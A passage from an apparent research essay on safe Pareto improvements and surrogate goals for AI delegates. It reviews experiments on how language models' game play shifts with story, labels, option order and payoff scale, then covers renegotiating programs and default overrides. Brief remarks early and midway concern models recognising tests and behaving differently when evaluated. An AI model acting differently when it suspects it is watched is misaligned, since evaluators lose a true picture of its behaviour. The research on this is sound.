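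More realistic tests would help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulated deployments brought all three measures of test awareness to within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in ordinary use. Britain's AI Security Institute compared its test scenarios with records of its own staff using a coding agent. No comparable records exist for surrogate goals, because nobody yet makes surrogate threats in ordinary use. Testers could insert staged threats into records of real work, but the threats might still look out of place.

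### The same game in a different story

SPIs that don't involve threats also need delegates to ignore differences in story and labels. Framing noise is variation in play caused by these differences, not by the structure of the game. Several recent experiments measure it, although none was designed to test SPIs.

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) calls two descriptions of a game payoff-equivalent if they have the same payoffs once the actions are matched up. Isomorphism in SPI theory is the same except that it also allows payoffs to be rescaled. The paper's robustness score is perfect if the frequency with which a model chooses each action is the same under all descriptions, so it compares frequencies, not pairs of outcomes. The data come from the published charts of an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari. In a version of Chicken, GPT-4 cooperated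 in none of 300 trials when the story was a business meeting, and in 297 of 300 when it was a conversation between friends.

The shifts in newer models are often smaller but still large by the standards of an SPI. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios about subjects such as autonomous weapons and election manipulation, each structured as a simple two-player game. Fifteen models played against copies of themselves. Adding numerical payoffs to the scenarios made the models choose the outcome with the highest total payoff 10.6 points less often, on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, they played a Nash equilibrium 7.7 points more often.

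Models differed widely around these averages. The share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. It hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, models played the equilibrium 91% of the time on average. In the original stories, both players cooperated in 47% of cases.

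Some of this deviation may be a reasonable response to the story. A model that reads about autonomous weapons may care about the people they would kill, who don't appear in the payoff table, and a model given no numbers has to guess the payoffs from the text. Oesterheld and Conitzer would count such context as part of the game, so these results don't strictly refute their isomorphism assumption. But a principal loses just as much from a mismatch when the delegate has a good reason for it.

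A new story does not always change behaviour. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a game about contributing to a common fund as a story about a community project. Llama-3.3-70B still contributed generously, and OpenAI's o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but still tended to free-ride. The comparison is weak because it uses a single run with the new story and an average of five runs with the original.

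The length of a story can matter as well as its content. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) repeated its experiments with the games presented as a chief executive's financial decisions. It suggests that the extra wording leaves smaller models with less capacity to work out the game itself. An SPI usually adds such wording, since the delegates need an explanation of why a clash of unarmed leaders counts as war.

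Explaining the agreement can also change play. When Cobben and colleagues added text describing binding contracts to their Chicken scenarios, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38%. When they added messages between the players instead, crashes rose to 26%. Models that learned that the other side would swerve often drove straight. A promise from the other side changes what it makes sense to do, so this isn't purely a framing effect. But the instructions for an SPI also give each delegate information about the other, and in a game like the Demand Game, a delegate might take an agreement to disarm as a sign that the other side will back down.

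### Labels and the order of options

Renaming a game's actions produces an isomorphic game, but it often changes how models play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four older open models play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 50 rounds against copies of themselves. When asked only for an action, the three larger models cooperated in every round. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs didn't change this, but replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels ended the constant cooperation. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, no model settled into constant cooperation in any dilemma.

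Written reasoning weakened the effect of the words. Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round when it answered immediately and in almost none when it reasoned step by step. A principal who tests a delegate with step-by-step reasoning and uses it without, or the reverse, might therefore see very different play, even if the payoffs and labels are the same.

The order of the options may determine who wins. In another of their games, two players want to attend the same event, but one prefers opera and the other football. When the models answered immediately and coordinated, they chose opera in essentially every round, although the second player knew that it preferred football. Opera may have won because it came first in the prompt. If so, listing the options in a different order in the transformed game could change which player gets their preferred event.

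Cobben and colleagues tested the effect of option order in games where both players have to choose the same option. With the default order and explicit payoffs, the models succeeded 85% of the time. Shuffling the options reduced this by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### The same game in different units

SPI theory also assumes that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't affect play. Han, Huynh and colleagues tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026). They used a Prisoner's Dilemma about a criminal interrogation and multiplied the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Five commercial models each played 2,000 ten-round games against themselves across five languages, making 200,000 decisions in total. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via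 Game Theory* (2025) had already used a smaller version of the design with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |

The table probably overstates the error in a typical SPI. It compares the most and least cooperative of ten scales, and the largest departures occurred where the penalties were tiny fractions. Halving every payoff, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld do in their version of Chicken, is a much smaller change. Most of the models are also small, inexpensive versions, and early differences can grow over repeated play. Still, even Claude Haiku 4.5 varied by more than the 4.4 points used as a yardstick for surrogate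 goals. The effect depends on the model and the prompt, since rescaling didn't break the pattern of constant cooperation in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results.

### Are the shifts random?

Language models' answers vary considerably even when the prompt stays the same. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 models five times on the same 278 scenarios, individual answers matched the model's most common answer to that scenario 92% of the time, so two runs on the same prompt give different answers roughly 8% to 15% of the time. A guarantee about pairs of outcomes would fail fairly often with these models, even if the default and transformed games had identical descriptions.

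The framing effects are a separate problem, because they don't average out over many runs. Adding payoffs changed Cobben and colleagues' overall score by 10.6 points, while the score varied by only 1.6 points between runs. Han and colleagues shuffled the payoff scales among the games in their data to see how much variation chance alone would produce. For every model, the shuffled data varied as much as the real data at most 0.3% of the time. Suspicion of being tested is also unlikely to explain much of the shift in the *GT-HarmBench* scenarios. A check of ten models' written reasoning found signs of such suspicion in only 0.34% of samples, although a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing.

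Each model thus has its own systematic bias. Of the ten pairs of models that Han and colleagues compared, six had cooperation rates that tended to move in opposite directions as the scale changed. An average over many models is therefore a poor guide to how any one delegate will behave. A principal could in theory measure a particular delegate's bias and correct for it, but the correction may not carry over to other conditions. For example, with very small penalties, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 22 points less when its instructions described it as cooperative than when they described it as selfish, but with larger penalties it cooperated 21 points more.

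Who loses from a systematic bias depends on whether both sides have it. In the unarmed version of the Demand Game, Aliceland's expected true payoff is 1 plus the probability that Alice demands, minus the probability that Bob demands. If both delegates are copies of the same model and their prompts treat them alike, they demand equally often, so each country expects exactly 1, however much the new story changes the model's behaviour. Neither could have expected more than 1 by default, so neither loses on average. A bias towards the first-listed option or the first player could make one delegate demand more often than the other.

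Using different models for the two delegates offers no such protection. Suppose both delegates would demand with probability 1/6 in the armed game, as in the randomising equilibrium, so that each country expects 0.83. If Alice's probability of demanding stays the same in the unarmed game, Aliceland is worse off once Bob's rises by more than about 17 points. Cobben and colleagues found shifts of 20 points or more in the most sensitive models. If the unarmed story raises Bob's probability by 20 points, Aliceland expects 0.80 and Bobbesia 1.20.

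## Can the correspondence be made exact by design?

A story about unarmed leaders can make Bob bolder only if he plays the unarmed game. The parliaments could instead have Alice and Bob submit sealed orders for the original, armed dispute, and open both before any soldier moves. If both leaders order an armed demand, the parliaments have both sides refrain with their armies ready. Otherwise they carry out the orders as written.

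With an override like this, the delegates choose only once, in the default game, and a fixed rule then replaces war with mutual restraint, which is worth 6 more to each country. All other outcomes stay the same. The benefit is the same as in the transformed game, but there is no second game for the delegates to play differently, so labels, stories and new random draws can't cause a mismatch. The envelopes must still contain the orders that Alice and Bob would have given if nobody had thought of the override.

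### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* works out such a design for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Each player starts with a default program and wraps it in a renegotiation program. The wrapper adds a renegotiation function, which assigns every outcome a replacement that is at least as good for both players, and in at least one case better for somebody. A renegotiation program then takes these steps:

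1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it does whatever its default program would do against that program.
2. If so, it works out which outcome the two default programs would reach against each other.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If both give the same replacement, it plays its own part in the replacement. If they differ, it plays its own part in the default outcome.

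The table shows four runs in the Demand Game. All demands are armed, and Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Alice's default | Bob's default | Default outcome | Replacements for war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always demand | Always demand | War: −5, −5 | Both programs: both sides refrain | 1, 1 |
| Always demand | Refrain if the other always demands | Alice wins: 2, 0 | Not needed | 2, 0 |
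| Always demand | Always demand | War: −5, −5 | Alice's: Alice wins. Bob's: Bob wins | −5, −5 |
| Always demand | Always demand | War: −5, −5 | Bob's program doesn't renegotiate | −5, −5 |

If both programs renegotiate, the result is either the default outcome or a replacement at least as good for both players. This alone proves that the change is an SPI, and it holds for any pair of default programs, even if they treat isomorphic games differently, play dominated actions or aren't sensible in other ways. The second step runs the two defaults against each other without their wrappers, so a default program that would get tougher against a renegotiation program is never run against one at this step.

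Programs that use random numbers need to use the same ones, for example from a public source. Suppose the default programs each demand with probability 1/6, and each renegotiation program simulates both defaults with its own random numbers. Alice's program may then predict a war when Bob's doesn't. Each side ends up demanding with probability 5/36, so war still breaks out 1.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% by default. Each country's expected payoff rises from 0.83 to only 0.88, whereas with shared random numbers it would rise to 1.

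Other mistakes in applying the rule do little harm as long as both armies stay in place, whereas a country that disarms can lose 7 from a single misunderstanding. If only one side notices that war is coming, it refrains and the other takes the desert, an outcome both prefer to war. If Alice's side wrongly expects a war and refrains, Aliceland gets 1 instead of 2. Suppose war has a probability of 10% and the override works in 95% of those cases. The benefit is then at least 0.57 per dispute, so a country would have to give up a victory by mistake in 57% of disputes to cancel this benefit.

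### What renegotiation guarantees

Players will use these programs only if they expect to do at least as well with them. The paper assumes that each player chooses the best program given its own beliefs about the other's program, which may be wrong. It proves that each player then likes some renegotiation program at least as much as its original one, provided the player is certain that nobody punishes renegotiation. This means that a program that fails to reach an agreement with a renegotiation program must respond the same way it would have responded to that program's default. Under this assumption, even a parliament certain of victory has no reason to refuse to renegotiate.

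That still leaves the third run in the table, where both sides want to avoid war but choose different replacements. To reduce this risk, each program in the paper can name a set of acceptable replacements. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Each set can depend on the other player's set. Otherwise, the rule might select a modest outcome that Alice included in case Bob was stubborn, even if Bob was more generous and would have accepted a better one.

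The paper's main theorem is that, under further assumptions about beliefs, players always like programs that secure them their Pareto meet minimum at least as much as programs that don't. A player's Pareto meet minimum is their lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse.

In the full Demand Game, this guarantee is useless. When an armed country invades an unarmed one, the invader gets 5 and the other country gets −5. This outcome is efficient because the invader can't get as much in any other way. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore −5 for each country, the same as its payoff from war. If both countries are certain to keep their armies, the efficient outcomes are the peaceful ones and the minimum rises to 0, so each country does at least as well as if it had given way.

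Suppose the defaults would lead to war between two armed countries. Alice's program adds to its set every outcome that gives Bob a payoff of exactly 0 and Alice at least 0, and Bob's does the same with the roles swapped. The sets then share the outcome that gives both 0, so the programs can always agree on something at least that good. But the only way to give both countries 0 is a lottery that still leads to war one time in six. The paper also shows that one can't guarantee much more than this minimum. Players with certain beliefs end up barely above it even after many rounds of renegotiation, each of which has to improve on the last, because each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the end and so makes only tiny offers.

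The theorem needs three assumptions besides the players' preference for larger sets when they are otherwise indifferent:

- Programs that never renegotiate respond to a renegotiation program as they would to its default.
- If Alice's program adds these outcomes to its set, Bob's may accept some of them but doesn't otherwise change its own set.
- Adding outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the one currently selected never leads the selection rule to an outcome that is worse for somebody.

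The second assumption is the most doubtful. Once Bob can count on 0 instead of −5, he has less to lose by withdrawing his more generous offers. Alice's program could add the outcomes only if Bob's offers stay the same, but the published proof doesn't cover that version.

The setting is also idealised. The programs read each other's code without error, recognise whether it follows the right template, and always finish running. The players know each other's payoffs, and all of them take part.

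### Commitments that depend on the default

Players who aren't programs can do something similar if they can prove what they would have done. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* calls this default remapping. The players reveal their default actions and commit to a rule that maps every combination of defaults to the actions they will take. Once they have acted, anyone can check whether they followed the rule.

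Players struggle to reveal a default credibly, because they can claim to have planned anything. In the paper's examples, people take their decision from elsewhere. If everyone knows that a player intends to copy a public figure or follow a forthcoming paper's recommendation, the default becomes public as soon as the figure acts or that recommendation is published. The player can commit to the rule before then.

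If all players can do this, they don't need assumptions about how different games correspond. An SPI exists exactly when at least one outcome that could occur by default is inefficient. A computer can check this in polynomial time and also find the best rule for goals such as the highest expected total payoff.

In the Demand Game, a joint override can change the war payoff without changing the others. A token game without payments cannot, because it has to leave the peaceful payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 unchanged, and the only rescaling that does so also leaves war at −5.

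If only one player can reveal a default, the others still choose their own responses, so we again need assumptions about how they play. In the example with the two robots, Robot 1 could work out which project it would have chosen while stealing, and then work on that project without stealing. Its choice of project would then exactly match its choice in the old game. But Robot 2 has to stop guarding and choose a project in a game where its owner's payoffs are all higher by 1, so the owners must still assume that it treats this game like the old one.

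Finding a one-sided rule of this kind is NP-hard even with two players, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game. The rule has to lead to a part of the game that looks to the other player just like the original. If several matchings between the two preserve the other player's payoffs, each must also be an improvement, because nobody knows which one that player will follow. The paper also finds that deciding whether a game has a disarmament SPI, in which players only promise not to use certain actions, is NP-complete. A joint override avoids the search because the new outcomes don't have to resemble the old game.

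### Answering the default threat

Oesterheld and colleagues apply a one-sided override to surrogate goals with a three-step method. It detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the default threat, and answers the rewritten threat in a fresh conversation. If the first two steps are perfect, the model will certainly respond to surrogate threats just as it responds to default ones. Doing all three steps in one conversation would lose this guarantee. The researchers suspect, for example, that explaining surrogate goals in the same conversation could make the model answer in the style of a game-theory text.

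The failure rates of the first two steps limit how far off the concession rate can be. If detection and rewriting each fail in at most 2% of cases, the model responds to the right default threat in at least 96% of cases. The concession rate can then be off by at most 4 percentage points, whatever the model does in the remaining cases. That is less than the 4.4 points the rival could tolerate when burning money cost it 80 instead of 100.

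Checking these steps is also easier than comparing concession rates. A person can read a rewritten threat and judge whether the demand, the cost and the target are right. If 67 randomly chosen threats all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 4.4% would fail. Comparing concession rates directly took about 1,500 responses to each kind of threat to establish the same limit.

The check has gaps. A rewritten threat may state every fact correctly but sound milder than what the rival would have written, and models are sensitive to wording. The model may also refuse to rewrite threats, as GPT-3.5 often did in the experiments.

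### Outcomes without a counterpart

Some surrogate threats have no correct translation. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the default threat would draw in a third party, but a simple surrogate threat would not. Suppose negative ads about the business would also hurt its main supplier, who would then urge the owner to give in. Burning money wouldn't hurt the supplier, so the supplier would stay out. The rewritten threat could include an imaginary plea from the supplier, but nobody knows how hard the supplier would have pressed. If the translation leaves the plea out, the agent may give in too rarely, which would hurt the rival.

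A second difficulty arises when the target can do more than give in or refuse. The owner's agent might respond to the threat of negative ads by preparing a positive campaign. If the rival instead threatens to burn money, there are no ads for the campaign to counteract. Running it anyway would waste the owner's money, but if it would have persuaded the rival to back down, dropping it means the rival faces a weaker response than it would by default. Even a simple message to the police about the default threat would have to be adapted to suit the surrogate one.

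Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one could instead measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. This would not require matching individual responses, but it gives up the exact correspondence that the override was supposed to provide. The tester would again be comparing averages, which depend on which opponents are in the test.

A joint override largely avoids this problem because it needs a better outcome, not an equivalent one. Any of the three peaceful outcomes can replace war in the Demand Game, and the parliaments don't have to decide which one most resembles war. But the version of renegotiation for more than two players works only if every player's program accepts the same replacement, so any one player can block it. The agreement could also leave someone who hasn't submitted a program worse off.

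### Defaults written for the override

Like the merchant who expected unarmed bandits, players may choose tougher defaults because they know about the override. The guarantee holds only relative to the defaults they submit.

Players in the Demand Game have a strong incentive to choose tougher defaults. Suppose an override turns war into mutual restraint, and Alice is deciding whether to write "demand" or "refrain". Demanding gets her country 2 instead of 1 if Bob refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if Bob demands and the override works. It is worse only if Bob demands and the override fails, when her country gets −5 instead of 0. Demanding is better on average unless it would lead to a real war more than one time in six, so if the override is reliable, both sides should always demand.

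Each country then gets 1, more than the 0.83 it could expect from the randomising equilibrium, but a country that would have won the desert loses half its prize. A weaker override can leave both sides worse off. If the programs replace war only with the lottery that gives each country 0, demanding is never worse than refraining, and it is better if the other side refrains. If both countries then demand, each gets 0 instead of the expected 0.83, and the probability of war rises from 1/36 to 1/6. The override still improves exactly on the defaults the countries submitted.

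Reading the other side's code doesn't solve this. Bob's program can confirm that Alice's default is to demand, but not that her parliament would have written the same default if renegotiation had been impossible. With human delegates, the other side can't even confirm that the envelope contains a sincere answer.

The original transformed game doesn't create this incentive, as long as the delegates really treat an unarmed clash as worth −5. This is an advantage of isomorphic games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld still use them in their latest work, although a joint override would improve more games.

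### Choosing between the designs

| | New payoffs or goals | Override |
|---|---|---|
| What the delegates do | They play the transformed game | They play the default game, and a rule may replace the outcome |
| What the principals must trust | The delegates respond alike to both games | The defaults are the ones the players would have used without the override |
| What they can check beforehand | How often the delegates choose each action in both games | The rule itself, and each step of detection and translation |
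| What they can check afterwards | Which actions the delegates took in the new game | Whether everyone followed the rule, given the stated defaults |
| Effect on incentives | None, if the delegates fully adopt the new payoffs | Often a reason to demand more |

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* points out another difficulty with new payoffs. To make it credible that a delegate pursues them, a principal has to let others closely examine how the delegate makes decisions. This may be possible for software, but it seems unattainable when a person makes the decision. An override requires less insight into the delegate's reasoning but more evidence about where the default came from.

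The principals could try to combine the designs by applying an override and also paying Alice and Bob as if any war it prevented had really happened. Alice and Bob would then have no financial reason to demand more. But if they know about the override, they may still find a war that won't actually happen less frightening than a real one, which brings back the framing problem. If they don't know about it, they have no reason to behave differently.

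It is easier to withhold information from software than from people. The principals can run a program on the original armed dispute without revealing what they will do with the answer, much as the three-step method withholds the surrogate threat from the model. But the people who choose or train the program may know about the override and pick a more aggressive program. The parties could limit this by agreeing to use only versions they had published before anyone proposed an override, though developers who expect overrides to become common could make their programs more aggressive well before any is proposed.
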